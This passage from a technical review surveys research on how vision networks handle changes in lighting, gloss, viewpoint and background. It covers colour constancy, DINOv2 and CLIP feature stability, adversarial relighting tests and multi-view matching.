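To see how the network arranges colours, they also compared each layer's activations for every pair of chips and drew a map in which chips with similar activations lie close together. In DeepCC's fourth layer, three dimensions captured nearly all the differences, and these resembled the dimensions of human colour vision: red to green, yellow to blue, and light to dark. After rotating and scaling the map to fit the Munsell system, they accounted for 91% of the variation in it, or 88% with CIELAB as the reference.

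The training did not require this arrangement, because choosing a neighbouring chip by mistake carried the same penalty as choosing one on the far side of the colour circle. The other architectures identified the paint more accurately than DeepCC but did not develop the arrangement, and none of their layers exceeded 53% on the CIELAB comparison. Finding a red-green direction in DeepCC therefore gives no grounds for expecting one in ResNet-50, even though both networks' paint classifications are stable.

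### Do people and networks lose constancy together?

*Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compared a network with people who had done the same task in virtual reality. The network predicts the reflectance at every pixel of an image.

Twenty people memorised a grey lizard under neutral light. After a minute in coloured light, they had to find it among five lizards of different colours. Choosing the lizard with the same reflectance as the original counted as 100% constancy, and choosing the one that sent the same light to the eye as the original had under neutral light counted as zero. For the network, the researchers averaged the predicted reflectance over each lizard and worked out which lizard colour the network would have treated as grey.

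They then disrupted the clues people are thought to use, one at a time. They either put the lizards on a leaf whose colour in the image stayed the same under every light, or added a bright object that always looked white, or shifted the average colour of the scene against the colour of the light. They made this last change either by adding coloured objects or by repainting what was already there. The table gives the change in constancy, in percentage points.

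| Clue disrupted | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface beneath the lizard | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 |
| Brightest region | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Scene average, by adding objects | −23 | −37 | −14 | −64 |
| Scene average, by repainting | −76 | −87 | −73 | −78 |

Repainting the scene impaired both by far the most. The network's agreement with people was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is people's agreement with each other. The best of six other methods scored 0.57.

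The similarity is real but somewhat less impressive than the overall score suggests. Heidari-Gorji and colleagues had fine-tuned the second half of the network on undisrupted images of the same two scenes under the same five lights, so only the drops in constancy on disrupted images test generalisation. Indoors, two simple formulas based on average colours and edges matched the human results nearly as well as the network did, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.77 against its 0.79. The network's advantage came from the outdoor scene, where its correlation was 0.68 and the formulas' were 0.35 and 0.49.

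The network also lost much more constancy than people did when objects were added. Part of this gap comes from the measure, because the network's predictions for the five lizards were so close together that small differences changed the index a lot.

*Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy* (2026) also gave a network a task that people had done, matching the lightness of two patches under different amounts of light. It defined the network's match as the reflectance at which the network's output was equal for both patches. The paper came to a different conclusion, that networks achieve constancy differently from people. Similar overall constancy is thus weak evidence of a similar computation, and the pattern of errors is more informative.

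### Gloss and the errors that people share

Human judgements are a poor standard of accuracy for some surface properties. *Color and gloss constancy under diverse lighting environments* (2023) found that people judge hue fairly consistently under different lighting, but their constancy for lightness and colourfulness is severely limited. Their judgements of gloss depended on the lighting and the object's shape, so a network that matches those judgements will not always match the surface's actual gloss.

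Gloss comes from mirror-like reflection, and a highlight's size, brightness and position depend on the light source and the curvature of the surface. *Gloss perception* (2021) points out that the same object can produce very different images, and that objects made of different materials can produce very similar ones.

Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021), in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, asked whether a network could learn to separate gloss from light using unlabelled images. They rendered 10,000 images of bumpy surfaces, either glossy or matte, under six lighting environments. Their network learned to compress each image into ten numbers and to predict images pixel by pixel.

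The ten numbers nonetheless grouped the images by gloss and by lighting. A linear classifier read gloss from them with 99.3% accuracy, about as well as from a second network trained to recognise gloss. The first network kept much more information about the lighting than the second. No single number predicted any property of the scene nearly as well as all ten together, so anyone looking for a single gloss unit would have missed most of the information.

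Storrs and colleagues then had 20 people rate 50 new surfaces that ranged from nearly matte to nearly mirror-like. They used the distance between an image's ten numbers and the classifier's boundary as the network's rating. The ratings of the network trained without labels accounted for 84% of the variation in the human ratings, compared with 40% for the network trained on gloss. The first network's ratings also predicted, image by image, when the shape or the light misled people.

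Part of that gap may come from the training task. The second network was trained only to sort surfaces into two classes, which may have made its output less informative about surfaces in between.

Five years later, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) used more varied images in *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*. They combined 36 shapes, 36 lighting environments and three viewpoints to make 3,888 pictures, each of an object on a plain grey background. For each picture, at least three of 295 online observers adjusted the reflectance of a reference object until it looked equally glossy. The averaged settings had a correlation of only 0.52 with the true reflectance, but a typical observer's settings had a correlation of 0.86 with those of the others who saw the same pictures.

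The team trained some networks to predict the human settings and others to predict the true reflectance. The smallest network had a single filter, w, covering 15 by 15 pixels. It slid the filter over the picture, kept the largest response and added a constant:

predicted gloss = max over positions p of (w · patchₚ) + b

The network's predictions correlated 0.65 with the human settings on shapes or lights it had not seen in training. Estimating the true reflectance well required a much deeper network, ResNet18, and about 380,000 extra images. ResNet18's predictions correlated about 0.9 with the true reflectance and less than 0.5 with the human settings.

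### Why shared errors point to an image cue

A short calculation shows how much of this agreement must come from shared errors. If two judges both track the true reflectance and make independent errors, the correlation between them is roughly the product of their correlations with the truth:

r(A, B) = r(A, truth) × r(B, truth)

A typical observer's settings correlated 0.46 with the true reflectance, and the averaged settings correlated 0.52. If errors were independent, the correlation between two sets of estimates would be the product of their correlations with the true reflectance. For one observer and the others, that product is about 0.24, far below the measured 0.86, so observers shared some of their errors. For ResNet18 it is 0.9 × 0.52, or about 0.47, so the network's accuracy alone is enough to explain its agreement with people. The one-filter network correlated 0.65 with the human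 settings. Even a perfect estimate of the reflectance would correlate only 0.52 with them, so this network must reproduce some of the human errors.

Errors that recur across observers and networks probably come from something in the image. In all 24 training runs of the one-filter network, the filter became a bright spot crossed by dark diagonal streaks, which resembles a highlight against shadow. A small lamp produces sharper and brighter highlights than an overcast sky, so any observer or network that relies on this pattern, rather than recovering the reflectance itself, will mistakenly rate the same surface as glossier under the lamp.

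The picture could also be so ambiguous that even the best possible judge would make these errors. ResNet18 estimated the reflectance well from single pictures, which is evidence against that explanation. But it was trained on a very large number of images from the same rendering program, so it may have relied on regularities that real scenes lack.

Morimoto and colleagues trained the one-filter network on human judgements. Its success shows that a simple pattern can predict much of what people report, but not that people use this pattern. Storrs and colleagues trained their network without human data, so its agreement with human errors is stronger evidence that learning from images alone can lead to such cues.

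The cue depends on the lights in the training images. The filter's colours ranged from yellow to blue, like sunlit highlights and skylit shadows. When the researchers shifted the colours of all the lights and gathered new judgements, the filter took on the new colours. The label "highlight pattern" fits such a unit fairly consistently, but how well "shiny material" fits depends on the light.

### Encoders that nobody trained on surfaces

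Most interpretability work on vision concerns general encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2, which learned from ordinary photographs. A small comparison in *PI-LIGHT* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that lighting has little effect on DINOv2's features. The team was building a system that relights photographs and wanted a way to check that the scene itself had not changed, so they compared DINOv2's last-layer activations for four versions of one scene.

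| What differs between the two images | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Light (first pair) | 0.980 |
| Light (second pair) | 0.971 |
| Image quality, in the same light | 0.898 |
| Image quality and light | 0.877 |

The degraded version came from an image generator run at too high a setting. The team wanted to penalise damage to the scene more than a change of light, so the order of the scores is what matters.

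As evidence about DINOv2 in general, the comparison proves little. It covers a single scene, and the researchers picked the layer because it worked best in their system. The scores are also hard to interpret without a comparison between unrelated scenes. Suppose every activation consists of a part of length 3 that is the same for all images and, at right angles to it, a part of length 1 that is specific to the image. Two images whose specific parts have nothing in common would still score

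(3 × 3 + 0) / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

Activations can include a large part that is common across inputs, as DINOv2's do in the position patterns that appear even for pure noise. A similarity score of 0.97 could then mean that the parts specific to each input have a similarity of only 0.7.

*Φeat* reports a larger test with less reassuring results. Vecchio and colleagues rendered 972 materials on six shapes under four lights. They assigned each image to one of 16 kinds of material, such as wood or metal, based on the images with the most similar activations. When only the light changed, the assigned kind changed in 40% of comparisons for CLIP, 28% for DINOv2 and 24% for DINOv3. The activations of two images may therefore be very similar overall but still differ enough to change the kind of material assigned.

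The effect of light also depends on the layer. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PixIE*, compared DINOv3's patch tokens for pictures taken in good and poor light, and separated the effect of darkness from that of the noise that comes with it. For both, the similarity between the pictures' tokens rose with depth over the 12 layers, so features from early layers are likely to be more sensitive to light than those from late layers. Their image enhancer uses several layers because the last one is the most stable but may lose fine detail.

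### Relighting chosen to mislead

An average over a few lights can miss a rare light that makes a model fail. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, searched for such lights. They used 300 photographs from 30 categories and specified new lighting for each by the position, strength and spread of three lamps. An image generator, IC-Light, then redrew the photograph under those lamps.

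A search program tried 20 arrangements per round for up to 200 rounds. It favoured arrangements that lowered CLIP's confidence in the correct category and penalised those that made the picture look too different from the original. As a control, the team relit the photographs with random lamps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four versions of CLIP, which chose among 80 categories, and for two vision-language models that answered questions about the photographs.

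| Model | Original light | Random light | Misleading light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 |

The search used only CLIP encoders. The two LLaVA models, which use CLIP as their vision encoder, failed on many of the same pictures, so the encoder's failures carried over to their answers. The largest encoder, EVA-CLIP, was the least affected. All of these models are well behind current ones, so the figures are not estimates for the models of late 2026.

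The last column shows that a search can find misleading lights, but the column for random lamps is a better guide to how often a change of light causes errors under typical conditions. Even that column may overstate the effect of light, because some of the errors could come from changes to the objects themselves. Liang and colleagues found that IC-Light changes the colours of surfaces as well as the light on them, in one case altering a carpet.

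An automatic judge also rated the relit pictures much less natural than the originals, at 2.1 to 2.6 on a four-point scale compared with 3.65. An older method of adding light produced equally low ratings but reduced accuracy by at most three points, so unnaturalness alone does not explain the failures. A useful control would be to redraw each photograph with IC-Light under its original light and then measure accuracy.

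These results are compatible with the high similarity scores in *PI-LIGHT*, even setting aside the difference between CLIP and DINOv2. A classifier changes its answer when the activation crosses a boundary between categories. If an image's activation is near a boundary, a small shift in the right direction is enough to cross it, and the search was designed to find such directions.

### Training a scene code and a light code

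Researchers can train a network to produce more stable features. *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024) describes a network trained on photographs of 985 indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 different lighting conditions. An encoder turns each photograph into a scene code and a light code. During training, a decoder receives the scene code from one photograph and the light code from a second photograph of the same scene under different lighting, and has to reproduce the second photograph.

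A scene code could simply copy the light, or the light code could carry details of the scene. The researchers used two devices to prevent this. They added a penalty on the difference between the scene codes of the two photographs, and they let the light code act on the decoder's activations F only through

new F = F × (1 + α · tanh(m(L)))

Here L is the light code, m is a small network and tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1. With α set to 0.005, the light code can change any activation by at most half a per cent, so it can have a visible effect only by acting the same way at many positions. Removing this limit raised the error in the relit pictures from 0.297 to 0.471.

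Setting α to zero turns off the light code, and the decoder then produces an image that resembles a map of albedo, the graphics term for the reflectance of a matte surface. The network was not trained on any albedo maps, yet its estimates were competitive with those of specialised methods. This ability emerged from the relighting task, whereas the penalty directly trained the scene code to stay the same under different lighting. A code that was identical for every scene would also satisfy the penalty, so the researchers added a term that keeps the codes spread out.

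The separation is incomplete for overall colour. When the team rescaled the three colour channels of each relit picture to fit the true picture, the error fell by a quarter, from 0.297 to 0.222. Such colour shifts are expected because a green pixel can come from green paint in white light or white paint in green light. The method also needs photographs of the same scene under several lights, which are expensive to collect.

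### Training on one material under many lights

Vecchio and colleagues tried to get stable features without a separate code for light. They continued training DINOv3 on about a million rendered images. The training rewarded similar activations for two images of the same material, even when the shape and light differed, and dissimilar activations for images of different materials.

The clearest gain was in finding all the patches of an image that share a material with a chosen patch. The overlap between the selected region and the correct one rose from 0.599 for DINOv3 to 0.776. Stability under new light improved much less. The assigned material category differed between two lights in 22% of comparisons, compared with 24% for DINOv3. When the shape changed instead, the category differed in 31% of comparisons, compared with 37% for DINOv3.

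An early version of the encoder, trained on only one picture of each material, became better at selecting materials within an image, but its accuracy at naming the kind of material dropped to 35%, from roughly 60% for DINOv3. Adding pictures of the same material under other lights and on other shapes raised accuracy to 51%, and explicitly pushing different materials apart raised it to 64%. The final encoder was trained only on rendered images. It does not keep material, light and shape in separate parts of its activations, so a researcher could use it to match materials but could not read off the light.

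### Keeping the light as information

Making features insensitive to lighting discards information that a later computation may need. DeepCC, for example, had to use clues about the light to identify the paint. Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, therefore trained a network to represent the light explicitly. They used images from a virtual house, with each view rendered under ten lighting conditions. They trained one part of the network's output to be similar for images of the same place, and a smaller part to be similar for images under the same lighting.

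A linear probe on the new method's full output recognised 21.7% of ImageNet photographs, against 20.2% for the same network trained only to match places. Both figures are low because the networks had learned from a small set of rendered rooms. On photographs taken in the dark, the new method was better at naming the type of lighting (52.8% against 50.1%), but any difference in naming objects was small enough that it could be chance variation between runs.

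Probes on the inner layers suggest that the new method's benefit comes from keeping more information about the lighting through the final block. In the comparison network, accuracy at identifying the lighting fell by nearly half in that block. A probe on the final output can therefore miss lighting information that was available one block earlier.

The two parts of the output did not cleanly separate the scene from the light. The lighting part alone was enough to recognise 10.7% of ImageNet photographs, about a hundred times the rate of guessing among 1,000 categories. Letting some of the output represent both scene and light worked slightly better than a strict division, which makes sense because shadows and reflections depend on both. Reserving half of the output for lighting reduced ImageNet accuracy to 19.4%, below the comparison network's.

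Zhu and colleagues also replaced the rendered lightings with simple edits to brightness, contrast and hue, which anyone can apply to an existing photograph. The gains were then no larger than the variation between runs. Such edits cannot reproduce the shadows and highlights that a new lamp creates.

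## Do features stay the same when the viewpoint changes?

A change in viewpoint, like a change in lighting, alters a photograph in ways that simple pixel edits cannot reproduce. As a camera moves around a dog, one ear disappears behind the head and the snout points in another direction. A unit that responds to dog heads from every side has to give similar activations for very different images.

### A dog-head detector built from two views

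Olah and colleagues worked out how InceptionV1 detects heads that face left or right. Over three layers, one group of units combines parts such as eyes, snout and fur to detect a left-facing head, while a mirrored group detects a right-facing one. Negative weights connect the two groups, so evidence for one direction lowers the response for the other. Later units take positive input from both groups and respond to a head facing either way. The team called this pattern "unioning over cases".

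In a simplified version, let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one:

left = ReLU(l − r)

right = ReLU(r − l)

head = left + right

A left-facing head with l = 3 and r = 0 gives a final activation of 3, and so does a right-facing head with l = 0 and r = 3. A jumble of eyes and snouts that matches both arrangements equally, with l = 3 and r = 3, gives 0. A network that added l and r instead would give 6 for the jumble, more than the 3 it would give for either real head.

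Position also matters in the real circuit, where some units respond to a head joined to a neck only if the head is on the correct side. The final units respond to left-facing and right-facing heads at different offsets, so that the snout ends up in the same place either way.

Mirroring the photograph swaps the values of "left" and "right" and leaves "head" unchanged. The view-specific units are therefore equivariant to mirroring, and adding them produces an invariant unit. In this way, a network can build a feature with a more fixed meaning from features that depend on the view. But the invariance covers only the cases the network combines, so this circuit doesn't guarantee the same response to a head seen from above.

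Olah and colleagues inferred this account from the network's weights and had not yet tested it by editing those weights. They also noted that some more direct connections bypass the two paths, running from parts of heads to the later detectors.

### Finding the views where features change fastest

To measure sensitivity to viewpoint more generally, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, compared nine encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. They gave each view v of an object an instability score, which is the average difference between its activations and those of the neighbouring views:

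instability(v) = (1/n) Σ d(f(v), f(u))

The sum runs over the n neighbouring views u, f gives the encoder's activations for a view, and d is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity). Suppose view A has two neighbours at distances of 0.02 and 0.03, and view B has two at 0.25 and 0.31. A scores 0.025 and B scores 0.28, so a small camera movement changes the activations about eleven times as much at B as at A.

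The images came from two collections. Amazon-Berkeley Objects (ABO) contains computer models of 8,200 household products, each rendered from 72 angles, 5 degrees apart. Common Objects in 3D (CO3D) contains 1.5 million frames from videos that people took while walking around real objects. The researchers called a view unstable if its score exceeded the 97th percentile for that encoder and collection. If the 97th percentile were 0.2, view B would be unstable and view A stable. About 3% of views exceed this threshold by definition, so researchers can use the label to find each encoder's worst views but not to determine which encoder is the most stable.

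Unstable views fell into two groups. The first contains accidental views, in which the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape. A painting seen edge-on is only a thin line, and a small step to the side brings the canvas into view, so it makes sense that the activations change quickly. The second group contains views that the researchers thought were rare in training, such as an object seen upside down. A mattress seen from the front can be mistaken for a closed laptop, perhaps because photographs from that angle show laptops far more often than mattresses.

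To separate the groups, Michalkiewicz and colleagues sorted each encoder's unstable activations into two clusters and labelled the tighter one accidental. They interpreted the other cluster by looking at samples, without counting views in the training data. The version they published at ICCV in 2025 calls the views in this cluster "other", which is a safer name.

### Which failures come from the image?

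CLIP classified each image by comparing its activations with those for the category names. Many ABO categories overlap, so the main measure for ABO is whether the correct category was among CLIP's top five choices.

| Collection and measure | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABO, correct category in the first five | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| CO3D, correct category first | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |

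CLIP did slightly worse than chance on accidental views, since five random guesses among ABO's 103 categories would include the correct one 4.9% of the time. Its activations still contained information about the category, because a linear probe trained on them classified 63% of accidental views correctly, compared with 90% of stable ones. Much of CLIP's failure on accidental views therefore depends on how one reads the activations. However, the probe may have learned that a thin strip in this catalogue is usually a picture, which would not help with thin strips elsewhere.

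The researchers also checked whether different encoders were unstable on the same views. For each pair of encoders, they divided the number of views that both put in a group by the number that at least one put there. The average across pairs was 0.99 for stable views, 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for rare views.

The first figure is high almost by default. If 97% of views are stable for each of two encoders, they will score at least 0.94 even if they share no unstable views. The difference between the other two figures is more informative. Accidental views are often the same for encoders with different training data and architectures, which suggests that the cause is in the image. For example, an edge-on view of a painting shows almost none of the canvas. Rare views differ so much between encoders that the cause is more likely to be in each model.

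Similar training data do not guarantee similar weak spots. In the supplement by Michalkiewicz and colleagues, agreement for rare views was only 0.07 between CLIP and SigLIP, although both learned from images with captions. The highest agreement for any pair, 0.28, was between DINOv2 and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet.

The linear probe results for the nine encoders fit this explanation. In both collections, every encoder lost at least 12 percentage points between stable and accidental views. On the rare views in CO3D, SigLIP lost less than one point, while DeiT III, a transformer trained with category labels, lost more than 21.

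Training on more varied viewpoints could help with rare views. For accidental views, no training can restore a shape that the image doesn't show, so it would be more useful for a model to report that it is uncertain. A classifier could tell whether a view was unstable from that image's activations alone, with 82% to 97% accuracy on ABO and 72% to 77% on CO3D.

The division between the groups is imperfect, though. When a person labelled 2,000 ABO views as accidental or not, the encoders' labels matched the person's 78% of the time on average, and CLIP's matched only 69% of the time. Counting every unstable view as accidental raised the average to 90%, so many accidental views had probably ended up in the rare group. Such errors would lower the measured agreement between encoders. Lighting and camera height also varied between ABO renderings, so some of the instability may come from these rather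 than from the angle.

### Matching the same point from two sides

A feature with a low instability score can still change a lot over a large change in viewpoint. Suppose each 5-degree camera step turns an encoder's list of activations by 10 degrees in the same plane. The cosine distance between neighbouring views is 1 − cos 10°, or about 0.015, which looks very stable. But after nine steps, when the camera has moved only an eighth of the way around the object, the activations have turned by 90 degrees and their cosine similarity to the original is zero.

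In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested larger changes in viewpoint. They matched each location in one photograph of an object to the location with the most similar activations in a second photograph of the same object. They kept the 1,000 matches that most clearly beat the next best candidate, and counted a match as correct if both locations showed nearly the same point on the object's surface. If features had a fixed meaning for each surface point, they would match correctly between any two angles that show the point.

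The table gives the percentage of correct matches for pairs of views that differ by increasing angles. DINOv2 and CLIP are the base-sized versions, with 12 layers. Stable Diffusion is an image generator, and its row uses the second of its four decoder stages.

| Encoder and layer | 0–30° | 30–60° | 60–90° | 90–120° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 3 | 79.4 | 46.1 | 22.2 | 12.3 |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 93.6 | 63.7 | 29.4 | 14.9 |
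| DINOv2, layer 9 | 94.4 | 68.8 | 36.8 | 20.5 |
| DINOv2, layer 12 | 90.6 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 32.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, stage 2 | 91.2 | 58.9 | 25.7 | 11.1 |
| CLIP, layer 3 | 42.3 | 26.2 | 16.2 | 10.7 |
| CLIP, layer 12 | 22.1 | 15.6 | 11.4 | 7.9 |

Some decline is unavoidable because views that are far apart share less of the surface. But DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion perform almost equally well at small viewpoint changes and very differently at large ones, so the features must also matter. In DINOv2, tolerance to large changes grows with depth. The last layer is slightly worse than layer 9 at small angles but much better beyond 60 degrees, as one would expect if later layers combine view-specific features into more general ones. In CLIP, by contrast, deeper layers were less useful for matching.

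When El Banani and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's features to match chairs seen from very different viewpoints, a leg usually matched a leg, but often the wrong one. They suggest this happens because the features combine the kind of part with its position in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right". Labelled "chair leg", such a feature has a fairly fixed meaning, but the leg it picks out depends on the viewpoint. Parts that occur only once, such as the nose of an aeroplane, were easier to match across views.

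The encoders contain some information about shape, even though they have difficulty with matching. Trained probes predicted the distance and orientation of surfaces in a single image well from DINOv2's features, and less well from CLIP's. Models that did well on one single-image task tended to do well on the others, but single-image performance was a much weaker guide to how well a model matched points across large changes of view. El Banani and colleagues concluded that the features are "view-consistent, not 3D consistent".

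That conclusion applies to the raw activations, without a trained readout. When the camera moves, a surface point moves to a different part of the picture, so the position patterns that Lin and colleagues found in DINOv2, for example, could outweigh directions that follow the point reliably.

### Reading the camera's movement from features

Chen, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026), in *SeeSE3*, looked for information about the camera itself. They used videos of rooms in which nothing moved except the camera. Six numbers, written ΔP, describe its movement between two frames, three for the change of position and three for the rotation. The first test asked whether a single linear map W could predict them from the difference between the two frames' activations, z₁ and z₂:

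ΔP ≈ W(z₂ − z₁)

W has to be the same throughout the room, so a step to the left must change the activations in the same way in front of a bookcase as in front of a window.

The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average movement. DINOv2 scored −0.28, which is worse than guessing the average. Other encoders generally scored near or below zero, and raw pixels scored −5.29.

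The researchers then trained a small network φ, which they called an adapter, to rearrange each frame's activations before the subtraction:

ΔP ≈ W(φ(z₂) − φ(z₁))

With the adapter, DINOv2 reached an average R² of about 0.65 across three rooms. Raw pixels with their own adapter scored well below zero, so the encoder's features contribute to the result.

The three rooms were favourable cases. DINOv2 with an adapter had a positive R² in only 31% of 707 rooms from the same collection, ScanNet, and exceeded 0.3 in 3%. In a smaller collection with denser recordings and more accurate camera measurements, its R² was positive in 80% of scenes, so some of the ScanNet failures probably come from the recordings. DUSt3R, a model trained specifically to recover geometry, also had a positive R² in only 37% of the ScanNet rooms.

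Adapters can transfer to new rooms, but not reliably. Adapters trained on five rooms gave a positive R² in about 18% of 31 unseen rooms, and those trained on 200 rooms did so in about half. The share was still rising at 200 rooms.

Rotation was easier to read than distance moved. In a sweep of 3,328 adapter settings, R² was positive for rotation in 88% and for distance in 27%. The geometry of cameras explains the difference. If a camera with a focal length of f pixels moves sideways by t metres, a point Z metres away shifts in the picture by

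shift = f × t / Z

If a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels moves 0.1 metres sideways, a point 1 metre away shifts by 50 pixels and a point 5 metres away by 10. Turning the camera by 5 degrees shifts points near the centre by about 44 pixels, however far away they are. A model can therefore estimate how far the camera turned without depth information, but not how far it moved. Relative depths are not enough, because a camera moving twice as far through a room twice as large produces identical pictures, so the model also needs information about the usual size of things. Consistent with this, the team could read the distance moved from the standard DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images, but not from any version they trained on a single video.

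Those single-video versions also varied between runs. Chen and colleagues found that frames with similar activations had nearby camera positions about equally often across most training recipes, but the R² for camera movement ranged from 0.08 to 0.35 in four runs with identical settings. As with sparse autoencoder dictionaries, one training run may not be typical.

### Why following the camera can be useful

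A feature that encodes the camera's position cannot be invariant to viewpoint, because it changes whenever the camera moves. It may still be equivariant, meaning that a single rule predicts the change for every image. For example, a feature's activation might be the camera's angle around a mug, measured in degrees from the handle. Moving the camera by 20 degrees then adds 20 to the activation, whatever the starting angle. The feature also has a fixed meaning if it is labeled "direction of view" rather than "mug".

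A robot needs information about viewpoint to pick up a mug. An invariant mug feature indicates that a mug is present, but not which way to reach for the handle. A system that tracks how the camera has moved can also distinguish image changes caused by that movement from changes in the scene.

Chen and colleagues tested whether they could predict how a movement would change the adapted activations, φ(z). They ran the linear map backwards to convert a chosen movement into a change in activations, and added this change to the adapted activations of the starting frame. Then they found the real frame whose adapted activations were closest to the result. With DINOv2, that frame's camera position was within 0.3 of the target in 63% of cases, compared with 30% when they left the starting activations unchanged. An error of 0.3 corresponds to 30 centimetres, about 17 degrees, or a mixture of the two.

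So the adapted activations are approximately equivariant to camera movement. The raw activations failed the linear test, so this useful form of equivariance depends on the readout. Finding out whether the encoder's later layers use the same information would require interventions on the encoder.

Training a model on geometry does not remove its dependence on viewpoint. *SpatialArena* (2026) compared models trained to recover depth and camera positions, and found that their errors more than doubled when the camera was rolled (turned around its line of sight). A roll tilts the picture without hiding the object's shape, so these failures come from the models' reliance on upright photographs. But Zhang, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Extreme-View Geometry in 3D Foundation Models*, found that similar models could partly infer how two cameras were related from images that did not overlap,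 even without training on such pairs. Adjusting a small set of the network's parameters improved these estimates substantially, so much of the necessary information was probably there already.

### Training for stability across viewpoints

Duc, Sonnweber and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on video had no consistent advantage over models trained on still images in tasks that require three-dimensional understanding, even though video can show a scene from changing viewpoints.

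A more direct approach is to train the encoder to give similar activations for different views of the same object. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan et al., 2024) does this with a minimax method that finds the worst cases, then reduces the error on them. The training updated only a small share of each model's weights, 4% in the smallest model below. The table gives the accuracy (%) of three OpenCLIP models before and after training, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on ImageNet-V+, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints.

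| Encoder | ImageNet-V+, before | ImageNet-V+, after | ImageNet, before | ImageNet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 37.1 | 59.5 | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 44.2 | 61.7 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 53.2 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 77.3 |

The gap between the two collections shrank by about two thirds or more in each encoder, with no loss on ordinary photographs. For CLIP ViT-L/14, Ruan and colleagues report an improvement of 24 points on ImageNet-V+ but only 9.4 and 12 points on two other tests of viewpoint, so some of the gain may be specific to ImageNet-V+. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. These figures measure the stability of the final category, which can stay the same even if many individual features still change with the view.

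Making features agree across views can also move them away from those the original encoder learned. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) describes a model that processes several images of a scene together and gives matching activations to the same point in each. The more points the images had in common, the further the activations moved from those of the original encoder. Keeping them close to the encoder's activations preserved the original structure but limited how well the model could learn to match points.

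Robots need both kinds of feature, since the right action depends on the state of the objects and on where the camera is. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, trained one vision encoder for both. If x₁ and x₂ are its outputs for two views of the same scene, two parts of the training objective are

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

‖g(x₁) − g(x₂) − T‖²

Here f and g are small networks, and T is the known change in the camera's position and direction, rescaled. The first term is small when f gives the same output for both views. The second is small when g's output shows how the camera moved. One encoder can make both terms small because f and g can use different parts of its output. A third term pushes apart views of different scenes, which prevents f from giving the same output for every image.

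The researchers trained the encoder on robot demonstrations and still images of scenes, most of them simulated. On tasks such as putting a pen in a cup, success under new viewpoints, lighting and clutter was about 40% higher on average than for a robot trained only to imitate the demonstrations. It was 18% higher than for a robot trained with extra images from generative models, which failed to produce views much more than 30 degrees from the original.

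Each method had only 20 real-world trials per test, so a measured success rate of 60% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Leaving out the extra tasks, including the camera term, reduced success under new viewpoints by 25 points. But those tasks also included locating objects in the image, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of encoding the camera.

Handling new viewpoints required more data than handling new lighting or clutter. With ten variations of each scene, increasing the number of training scenes from 100 to 10,000 only raised success under new viewpoints from 27% to 43%. Yang and colleagues found that success grew roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each further gain of the same size would require several times as many scenes.

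Researchers can give a model the scene's geometry directly instead of collecting more views. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, for a system that plans a car's path from camera images. They estimated the depth of every pixel, converted it into a position in space, and gave the planner these positions along with features from a model trained on geometry. This made the system more robust to most changes in the camera's placement, without training on extra viewpoints. The improvement was clear when the camera was tilted up or down or mounted at a different height, and smaller when it was moved forwards or backwards along the car.

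## How far do background, texture and image quality change what a model recognises?

Putting an object in an unusual place can change the label a model gives it, even if the object itself looks almost the same. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the example of a commercial tagging service that recognised a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but missed cows on a beach.

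Their main experiment used wildlife cameras, which each photograph the same background repeatedly. A classifier trained on pictures from ten locations mislabelled 19% of new pictures from those locations and 41% of pictures from nine others. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered both error rates, but the rate at the new locations was still more than double the rate at the original ones. The wider background is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. The light, the camera and its angle also differ from place to place.

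Two years later, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the effect of the background. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs, either of the same broad category (a dog on a background from another dog picture) or of a random category. Both versions contain traces of cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them mostly reflects the background. Networks trained on ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random backgrounds than with same-category ones.

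### Has the effect shrunk?

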